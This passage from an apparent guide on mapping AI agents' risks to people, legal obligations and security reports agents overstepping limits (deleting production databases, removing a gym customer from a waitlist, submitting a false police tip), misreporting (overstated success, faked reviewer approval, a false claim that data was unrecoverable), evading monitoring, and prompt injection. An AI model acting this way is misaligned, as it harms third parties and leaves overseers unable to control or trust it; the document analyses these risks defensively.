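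The Act's wording limits the duty to tell people about AI to those who interact directly with a system. It probably protects someone who exchanges emails with an agent, but not someone whose booking the agent cancels without contacting them. Nannini and colleagues argue that transparency should reach everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. That would be good practice, but it goes further than the Act's wording.

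### When an office agent starts shortlisting applicants

Suppose the manufacturer that runs the invoice agent also has a general office agent. The register lists its purpose as "draft letters, arrange meetings and summarise documents", and it can use email, calendars and shared files. A warehouse manager asks it to read 140 applications for a supervisor's job, pick the best ten and arrange interviews, which it does within minutes.

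One request from a manager has moved the agent from managing email and meetings to ranking job candidates, a high-risk use that nobody registered. The agent needed no new tool, permission or model, so software that compares it with its register entry would find no difference. Nannini and colleagues list common kinds of agent with the laws that each triggers. A personal assistant mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, while a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk. They stress that the underlying technology can be identical.

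The agent's ranking was the final decision for the 130 applicants who will not be interviewed, because nobody read their applications. The manager can fairly say that he is making the decision himself only for the ten he will interview. Article 22 probably already applies to the other 130 rejections. The manufacturer would need to show that one of the exceptions covered them, and it has no procedure for applicants who ask for a person to review their rejection.

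According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines would treat linked actions as a single system even if they were divided among several agents, with one summarising the applications, another scoring them and a third sending the invitations.

Once the high-risk rules apply, most of the duties will fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies. The "deployer", which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as assigning people to oversee the system, keeping its logs and telling applicants about it. The manufacturer would normally be the deployer and the agent's vendor the provider. But under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system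 high-risk.

Whether the manufacturer has changed the purpose depends largely on what the vendor said the agent was for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would consider the vendor's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. If these present the agent as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, so the vendor is the provider and the manufacturer remains a deployer. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring would not be enough if the advertising showed it sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says companies that sell general-purpose AI may find this standard hard to meet, since many mention recruitment in their marketing.

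The manufacturer would be worse off if the vendor had clearly and consistently ruled out using its system for hiring. By using it for hiring anyway, the manufacturer would have changed the system's purpose and could become its provider, with a duty to document and assess a system it didn't build. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help by handing over information, but not if that provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

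It is still unclear whether one manager's request is enough to change a system's purpose. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues considered it unresolved whether the employment entry covers general-purpose platforms that customers use for screening but that vendors did not design for it. The Commission's draft, published in May 2026, partly answers that question, but it is not binding, and the Commission planned separate guidance on Article 25. The EU has also postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the change of roles cannot take effect before December 2027.

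Nannini and colleagues see two safe courses for vendors. They can block high-risk uses through both the contract and the software, or build the agent to meet the strictest rules it is likely to face. An employer can similarly base its map on what an agent can reach rather than on its stated purpose. The team can list the places that hold information about people, such as the applications folder and the payroll and sickness records, and ask what decisions staff make from each. Any agent that can open the applications folder can influence hiring, whether or not anyone has asked it to, so the office agent's access to that folder was already high-stakes before the manager typed his request.

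### Evidence of bias in hiring

There is little good evidence on how often deployed agents make wrong or unfair decisions about people. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give language models the same CV under different names, so any difference in treatment must come from the name.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested models that rank documents by how well they match a text, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. These models scored similarity and did not reason about candidates, so the figures are a poor estimate of how a current agent would behave.

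In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, whether to interview job candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias worked in a bare test but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

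The two experiments used different kinds of model and different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an employer can't assume which group an agent will disadvantage, or that a result from one set-up will hold in another. The manager's request for the best ten out of 140 resembles the selective instruction that produced bias in the later experiment.

The manufacturer could not detect such a bias by looking at one shortlist. If half of the 140 applicants were women, choosing ten at random would still produce a split of seven to three or more uneven about a third of the time. A better check would be to run the agent many times on the same applications with the names swapped. This would test only for bias linked to names. It would miss, for example, an agent that penalised career breaks, which affect women more often.

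The AI Act may not close this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act does not adequately address the fairness of agents' decisions. The paper notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that agents do not automatically count as high-risk.

### Personal data that moves between tasks

An agent can harm people through how it uses their data, even when it makes no decision about them. People share information for a particular purpose, and an agent with access to many systems can easily use it for another. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues described did this when it told a user's coworkers about a medical appointment. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not adequately address this problem for agents that work across people's private and professional lives.

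An agent's memory makes misuse of personal information harder to detect. If an applicant mentions a disability and asks for a later interview, the office agent needs that information to arrange the meeting. If the agent keeps the information, it could use it months later when a manager asks who would be suitable for night shifts. Somebody reading the log would not find either request suspicious.

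Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents and the GDPR in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the authority says that the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible for what the agent does with personal data. The authority also wants organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for different activities and users, limit how long the agent stores it, and be able to erase a person's data on request. An action map should therefore record what an agent keeps in memory as well as what it can look up.

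The Spanish authority also adopted a test from security engineering. An agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect individuals. The invoice agent, as first registered, fails this test because it reads email from anyone, has access to suppliers' bank details and edits their records without approval. Some of those suppliers will be sole traders, so a diverted payment could leave a person without income for the month.

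The test is quick and doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but passing it does not make an agent safe for the people it affects. The office agent could have ranked the 140 applicants unfairly even if every application was genuine and none contained hostile text.

### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a customer's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo this.

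ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The agent got the user the place in a class they wanted, so an evaluation that checked only task completion would have counted this as a success.

A team that mapped this agent by thinking only about its user would probably have given it a low score.

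| | Map drawn around the user | Map that includes other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is affected** | The user | The user, other customers and the gym |
| **Worst likely harm** | A booking for the wrong class | Another customer loses their place |
| **Reversibility** | Good: the user cancels the booking | Poor: the agent cannot restore the other customer's place |
| **Who would notice** | The user, on seeing the booking | Possibly nobody, until the other customer asks |

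The map drawn around the user gets reversibility wrong because it covers only the user's own booking. Cancelling that booking would not put the other customer back on the list. Gym staff might have been able to restore the customer's place, but only if somebody told them, and the customer, who had the most reason to complain, did not know what had happened.

It makes sense to mark access as high-stakes when it lets an agent change another person's record or get around a rule that shares out places. The gym's agent could do both. Marking every booking from a limited supply would make the map useless, since any of them can leave someone else without a place. To find high-stakes access, the team can ask whose records, other than the user's, each connected system holds and whether the agent's account can change them.

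An engineer can answer the second question for the organisation's own systems by creating two test customers and trying to remove one while signed in as the other. Running this test on another company's system without permission could itself be an attack. ASD advises companies that run online services to look for such weaknesses themselves, because agents might find and exploit them quickly. It recommends that people who use agents have a human review the agents' actions, particularly those that may involve outside services or other users. A team that can't test an outside system should therefore assume that its agent may be able to affect that system's other users.

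None of the three legal tests would have covered the gym's agent. Annex III does not list fitness classes, losing a place in one is hardly comparable to being refused credit, and the gym is not a federal agency. If the same agent removed someone from a waiting list for surgery or social housing, the harm could be severe, even though its tools and steps might be identical. The score for people therefore has to reflect how much losing the place would harm the person removed. The agent's owner often won't know who is on the list, so they should score the action for the person it could harm most.

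## Where agents create or breach legal obligations

An agent can create an obligation for its organisation by accepting terms, placing an order, promising a refund or renewing a contract. It can also breach an obligation by missing a deadline, disclosing confidential information, filing a false statement or deleting records the organisation must keep. The assistant that took another customer off a gym's waiting list also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed, so its user may have unknowingly broken the gym's terms.

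An agent usually creates an obligation by dealing with an outsider, such as by sending an email, placing an order or clicking "I agree". A team can therefore find most of the places where an agent could create obligations by looking at its tools. Breaches are harder to find because they depend on what the organisation has already promised or what the law requires of it. For example, deleting an old file is harmless unless a statute requires the company to keep it for another two years.

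An agent can breach an obligation by failing to act, which may leave no trace in its logs. From 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A customer service agent that kept trying to solve the problem itself could miss that deadline while appearing to work normally.

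### How an agent binds its organisation

An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract because it is not a legal person. But companies have made contracts through machines for decades, for example when a carmaker's stock system orders parts from a supplier's system. The law generally treats the machine as the company's tool and binds the company to the contract.

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A company therefore can't escape a contract just by arguing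 that nobody there intended it. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters also foresaw software that would learn from experience, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

Even where Section 14 applies, ordinary contract law determines whether an email was an acceptance and what its terms were. If a supplier announces a price increase and the invoice agent replies "Noted, thank you", the two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the manufacturer has agreed to pay more.

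The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. By these factors, the invoice agent's emails would be attributed to the manufacturer rather than the company that trained the model. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it.

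An employee who signs contracts is an agent in the legal sense, and the law of agency limits what that employee can commit the company to. If an accounts clerk accepted a supplier's new terms, the company could argue that the clerk had no authority to accept them and that the supplier should have realised this. It is less clear whether this argument works for software. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that AI agents are tools, but that courts could borrow the idea of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone is authorised to act for a company. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) replies that the idea is redundant if the agent is a tool, since its user is responsible anyway. Customers of an online shop may not think of the shop and its bot as separate.

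If Mik is right, an organisation may have less protection from an agent's promises than from a junior employee's. The agent's email would count as the company's own statement, and the company could not point to a job title that should have made the supplier doubt it. Any agent that can write to outsiders should therefore be marked for obligations on the action map, even if nobody intended it to negotiate.

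### Unexpected offers and mistakes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100, and the seller's agent offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer can cancel if they report the error promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. A seller can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen, but cannot remove the right to cancel by contract.

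This protection covers only errors by individuals. If the customer's AI agent had ordered 1,000, or the seller's agent had quoted the wrong price, the general law of mistake would usually apply. Under that law, if only one party made a serious mistake, that party can sometimes escape the contract, particularly if the other side had reason to know about it.

UNCITRAL's Model Law starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output, including unexpected output. Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this principle. It prevents the other party from relying on the system's action if two conditions are met:

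- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose a sales agent offers a $1,200 pump for $12. A trade buyer who orders fifty should realise that the price is a mistake, so the seller could probably refuse to deliver. If the agent had offered the pump for $1,100, the buyer would have had no reason to suspect an error, and the sale would stand. Article 8 also covers interference by third parties, which could include prompt injection. The article would help the seller against the attacker, but not against an honest buyer who accepted a plausible price.

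The first condition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected, so failing to look for the risk that an agent could misquote prices would not help it much. Mapping its agents therefore puts the company at little disadvantage, even though a written record of the risk suggests that the company expected it.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal found that the exchange should not have done so. To decide whether the seller had taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the seller's programmer knew. This approach suits fixed trading rules better than language models, because nobody writes a model's individual replies in advance. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would have inferred a user's intent from how the system was designed and used, but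 left the question to judges.

Plausible offers may cause more disputes than absurd ones. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer for being too generous. If the offer looked reasonable to the customer, the dealer would struggle to show that the customer should have recognised it as a mistake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

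The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

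Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. If a similar error misled 1,000 customers, damages alone could total about C$650,000.

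The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In a note to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. Because the chatbot only gave wrong information, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract or what would happen if it had issued the refund itself.

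### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US appeals court has since considered an agent that acts on websites. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

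The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed on 4 August and lifted the injunction. It held that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website under the federal law (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). The judges observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs direction from the user and navigation instructions from Perplexity's servers (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

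The ruling favoured Perplexity, but its reasoning could increase the legal risk for organisations that use such agents. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the site's owner may also try to hold the user responsible when the agent breaks the site's terms. The judges did not decide that point, since the appeal was about computer access rather than contracts. The case has also gone back to the district court, and judges could rule differently on an agent that needs less direction. Until the law is clearer, a company should read the terms of any website its agents log into, as it would if employees were doing the work.

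### Mapping duties to actions

This part of the map has to start with the organisation's legal duties, because an organisation can't tell from an agent's tools which duties the agent might breach. Contracts contain deadlines, confidentiality clauses and service levels. Licences and permits impose conditions, such as a limit on the number of users of a software product, which an agent could exceed by creating accounts. Statutes require companies to file returns and keep records, among other things. For each duty, a lawyer or contract manager records whom the company owes it to, what it requires, when it is due and what a breach would cost.

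The team then compares each duty with each of the agent's actions, and with the agent doing nothing, and marks whether each could trigger, meet or breach the duty. For the invoice agent, 60 duties and six options (the five actions in its scoring table plus doing nothing) make 360 combinations, but most will be blank. Starting with the duties that would cost the most to breach keeps the work manageable.

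Suppose the manufacturer buys packaging for $9,000 a month under a contract that ends on 31 March 2027. The contract renews for another 12 months unless one side gives written notice at least 90 days before that date. The purchasing manager wants to move to a cheaper supplier. The last day for giving notice is:

31 March 2027 − 90 days = 31 December 2026.

In early December, the supplier emails a reminder to the invoice address. The table shows how the invoice agent could affect this contract.

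| What the agent does | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the reminder because it is not an invoice** | Triggers | The contract renews, committing the manufacturer to another $108,000 |
| **Replies that the company looks forward to next year** | May trigger | The supplier could treat the reply as agreement to renew |
| **Sends the notice that the purchasing manager approved** | Meets | The contract ends, provided the notice goes to the right address in the right form |
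| **Sends a notice that nobody approved** | Triggers | The supply ends on 31 March, whether or not a replacement is ready |
| **Tells a rival supplier the current price** | Breaches | The supplier could claim damages under the confidentiality clause |
| **Schedules a payment after its due date** | Breaches | The manufacturer may owe interest |

Ignoring the reminder breaches no obligation, because the manufacturer was free to let the contract renew. But it creates the largest new obligation in the table. No limit on individual payments would catch the problem, because every $9,000 invoice in the following year would be genuine.

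The agent's registered purpose does not include managing contracts, so its owner, Helen Osei, might not expect it to appear in this part of the map. When clerks handled the mailbox, one of them would probably have forwarded the reminder to purchasing, even if no job description required it. When an agent takes over a mailbox, the team should ask what else its previous readers noticed.

Incoming notices are a particular risk because, under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a company can receive an electronic record even if no individual knows it has arrived. The record must reach a system that the company has designated or uses for that type of message, so the manufacturer could argue that the invoice address is not for legal notices. It would be safer to name a separate address for notices in every contract and have a person read what arrives there. A person should also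 keep the calendar of notice dates, because an agent that overlooks a reminder will not report the mistake.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Several companies usually contribute to what an agent does. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, companies that supply tools such as MCP servers, application providers, deployers and end users. A company may have more than one role. The table shows the three roles that matter most in a typical dispute.

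| Company | What it controls | What usually remains with the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | How it trains the model, the model's built-in safeguards, new versions | Checking that the model suits the task and that its output is correct |
| **Application provider** | The agent's standard instructions, its tools, the default settings, what it logs | Choosing permissions, and answering for what the agent does through the deployer's accounts |
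| **Deploying organisation** | The agent's purpose, data and permissions, and who approves its actions | Its promises to customers and suppliers, and its legal duties |

EU regulation divides duties in a similar way. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are each regulated, and different companies may be responsible for them.

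*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident involving a Cursor coding agent that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had trouble with a credential, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. One could blame the model, the coding product, the cloud provider for accepting the token, or PocketOS for keeping the token where the agent could read it. But a car rental business that lost its bookings would probably claim against PocketOS, because its contract was with PocketOS.

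The deployer can then try to recover its loss from a supplier. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and the supplier's contract often limits them. Standard terms for business software commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy, exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Some AI companies promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but those promises would not cover an unwanted order or a missed deadline.

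If the manufacturer paid $2,000 a month for the invoice agent, such a cap would be $24,000. Even if the application provider accepted full blame for the unwanted packaging contract, the manufacturer would still bear at least $84,000 of the $108,000 commitment, less whatever the packaging was worth to it.

IMDA advises deployers to clarify each party's obligations in the contract, particularly for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the gaps leave more risk than they can tolerate. A small company may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can ask for logs of the agent's tool calls. Without those logs, it could not show whether the model, the application or its own settings caused a loss. If the supplier refuses to provide them, the company can give the agent less access.

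The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, will let people claim compensation from the makers of defective software. It covers injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover a company's commercial losses, so a company would still depend on its contracts to recover those.

### The dispute over new liability rules

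Lawyers disagree about whether existing law can deal with AI agents. DeMott, who led the drafting of an influential summary of American agency law, argues that an AI agent's technical complexity does not change its legal status. A legal agent must be a person who consents to act for someone else, owes them loyalty and can be liable for losses, which requires assets. Software has no assets, so treating it as legally responsible could leave an injured person with nobody to collect from. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

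DeMott also warns that making AI agents into legal agents would have side effects. The law treats a principal as having notice of important facts that its agent knows. If courts applied this rule to the invoice agent, they might treat the manufacturer as knowing about a defective part because a supplier had mentioned it in an email the agent processed. DeMott sees a possible advantage, that the rule could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more cautious because the rule assumes knowledge in a human mind, and it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows".

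Other lawyers doubt that the old rules are enough. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called the question of liability to consumers "wide open". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes each company has a clear role, whereas agents spread responsibility across "many hands". They think that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve this problem, and that agents make it worse because each company in the chain knows less about what the others have done.

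The disagreement is partly about different kinds of claim. Existing law works well for contract claims. A company that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it was careful, so the other party rarely needs to know which part of an agent failed. Someone with no contract usually has to prove that a particular company's carelessness caused the harm. Moffatt did this easily, partly because Air Canada never explained why customers should have trusted its webpage more than its chatbot. A person harmed by a well-tested agent could find it much harder, and the UNCITRAL guide acknowledges that courts may struggle to apply existing law when nobody can explain or trace a system's output.

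One solution would be to make deployers liable for such harm without proof of carelessness and let them recover the cost from their suppliers. Victims would no longer have to work out which company was at fault, but small deployers could end up paying for defects in models they can't inspect. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder reform that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

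Companies that already deal with one another can settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a set of standard clauses for businesses that use automated systems. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the clauses. Two companies could agree, for example, that no order above $10,000 binds either of them until a named person confirms it. Such clauses can't protect strangers, who had no chance to negotiate them.

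A pending case in California may show how far existing law protects outsiders. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The agents allegedly took 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so even a clear ruling might not settle how a developer and a separate deployer should share responsibility.

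## Where agents touch security, and how authority passes between them

A security action that does little immediate harm can still be one of the most dangerous on an action map. If an agent deletes a backup, nobody loses anything until the live data fails, and then the loss is permanent. Someone who scored the deletion by its immediate effect would rate it trivial.

| Security-sensitive point | What an agent could do | What could follow |
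|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** | Read, copy or disclose a password, key or token | Whoever holds it can do everything its account allows |
| **Access rights** | Create an account, or give itself or someone else a wider role | Later misuse looks authorised |
| **Production systems** | Change or delete live data and software | The service stops, or continues with wrong data |
| **Backups** | Delete or overwrite them, or shorten how long the organisation keeps them | Damage elsewhere becomes permanent |
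| **Logs** | Delete or alter records | Investigators can't establish what happened or when it began |
| **Code release** | Approve or publish a software change | A flaw or malicious code reaches everyone who uses the software |
| **Defensive tools** | Turn off updates, a firewall rule or malware scanning | An attacker gets in who would otherwise have failed |

The team should give backups, logs and defensive tools the same severity score as whatever they protect, and look for agents that can reach several of these points at once. An agent with access to both a database and its backups can cause a permanent loss by itself, and if it can also edit the logs, nobody may be able to work out how the loss happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried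 out.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously evaded monitoring, and a similar share contained serious overstatements of success. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own traffic, so other organisations may see different rates. Some agents merged changes into the main version of the software without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A release system should therefore accept an approval only from the reviewer's own account, not from the agent that wrote the code.

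### Privileges and the size of the harm

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. For example, a maintenance agent with permission to delete a production database might do so because it mistakes the live database for a test copy, or because an attacker tricks it. It might also do so because it is misaligned and pursues its task in a way its operators would reject, such as clearing out records that keep causing a test to fail. Without the permission, the agent could not delete the database in any of these cases, so the organisation would not have to work out which was most likely.

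The same reasoning applies to defensive tools. The agencies describe an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which turns off security updates because they require restarts. A better-worded goal might prevent this, but only if someone thought of the problem first. Denying the agent permission to change the update settings would prevent it without relying on that foresight.

The cause of a failure affects how likely the worst outcome is. If an agent can take 50 kinds of action and one of them destroys data, a random mistake would trigger the destructive one 2% of the time, while an attacker would choose it every time. An average score might be defensible for an agent that only makes innocent mistakes, but it badly understates the risk from one that reads text from outsiders.

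An agent's privileges also include any access it can find for itself. The coding agent that deleted the production data of PocketOS, the car rental software company, used a token it had found in an unrelated file and was never meant to have.

### A deleted production database

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions another deletion, which the investor Jason Lemkin described in posts on X. In July 2025, he was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could still run commands on the live database, and it deleted the data.

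Lemkin described the loss publicly within days, since missing data is hard to overlook. The agent told him he couldn't restore the database, but he did. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

Replit was right to respond by changing the agent's access, because Lemkin's instruction had already been clear. The false statement about recovery also matters, because an owner who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. Staff should therefore test a restoration themselves before they accept an agent's account of the damage.

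An agent that works only on a development copy of a database can still reach production if it can read a file containing a production key, so separating the databases might not have protected PocketOS. Organisations have to separate the credentials as well as the data.

### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on other people's websites and servers in ways the company had not intended. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported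 in July and September.

The best-documented case is the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a killing.

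The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police only learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent much of that time following it up.

The model needed no password or special permission, because anyone can submit a tip. A register entry reading "web browser, no saved logins" would have looked harmless, but it covers everything a member of the public can do online, including reporting a crime or applying for a benefit in someone's name. An action map should therefore list reading web pages and submitting forms as separate actions, since many research agents only need to read.

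Most of the behaviours in Anthropic's report are forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Refused requests are therefore worth watching, and a series of them should alert someone, because a blocked agent may look for another route.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reading old transcripts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and was still under way in October. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. The report is therefore good evidence that such actions happen, but nobody can use it to estimate how often.

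The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably. It is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. That result is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so it is weaker evidence of how the tooling would handle a new kind.

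Telling a model that its surroundings are real may not be enough to restrain it. In its September assessment of the more serious incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

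### Prompt injection

An outsider with no account on an organisation's systems can still influence its agents by putting instructions in text they read, which is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools return as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but the model learns this priority from examples and has no fixed rule separating commands from data, as ordinary software would.

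The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Malicious text can also arrive in a tool's output or description. If the agent saves that text to memory, it can take effect in a later task.

Attackers already plant prompt injections in public places. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempted injections in 72 hours. Many of these attempts may have failed.

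Models are also becoming harder to fool. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported on one improvement in October. A low failure rate helps less than one might expect, though, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a model obeys one hostile message in 1,000, and an attacker sends 1,000 of them. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

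1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Designers therefore also try to limit what a successful injection can achieve. Reid and colleagues describe one method in which a quarantined agent, with no permission to act, reads untrusted text and passes on a paraphrase. In another, which they recommend mainly against data leaks, a planning agent writes a script, and separate software runs it while tracking where each piece of data came from. If the agent writes the script before it reads anything untrusted, hostile text can change the values in the script but can't add a step. For example, a supplier's email could not add a step for changing bank details to a script for paying invoices.

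None of this stops an ordinary lie, such as a fraudster's email that announces a supplier's new bank account and contains no hidden command. If updating bank details is part of the invoice agent's job, the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still divert the payments. Phoning the supplier to check the change would help prevent this, but better resistance to prompt injection would not.

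### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, and one user entered the name of the file that held the system's billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

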